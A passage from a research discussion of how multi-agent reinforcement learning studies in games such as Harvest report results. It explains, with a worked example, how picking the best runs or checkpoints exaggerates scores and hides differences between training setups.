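Training results depend on chance, and studies differ in how many runs they report and how they combine them. Agapiou and colleagues averaged three runs, and Willis and colleagues averaged five. Duque and colleagues, following the contest's practice, evaluated the best of their ten Harvest agents 100 times, which gives a precise score for that agent only. If they compared that score with the published averages for Agapiou and colleagues' baselines, part of the agent's lead comes from choosing the best of ten.

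Reporting only the best runs can hide much of the difference between two training setups. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest experiments, groups averaged a collective return of 208 when agents kept 46 per cent of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent, with standard deviations across runs of 231 and 45. If runs follow a bell curve, the best of five lies on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives roughly 477 and 592. Reporting only the best runs would shrink the difference from 332 to about 116, because the setup with more variable results gains more from the selection.

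Tuning raises the same problem when researchers report mainly their best settings, as Jaques and colleagues did. Agapiou and colleagues tuned their agents on a limited set of games without using the test scores, and say their results are only a rough guide to what standard methods can do. Duque and colleagues found training in the negotiation game unstable, so for each agent they used the saved version with the best return instead of the last one. An owner who can train many agents and keep the best may reasonably care about the best run, but an owner who can train only one agent needs to know how often training fails.
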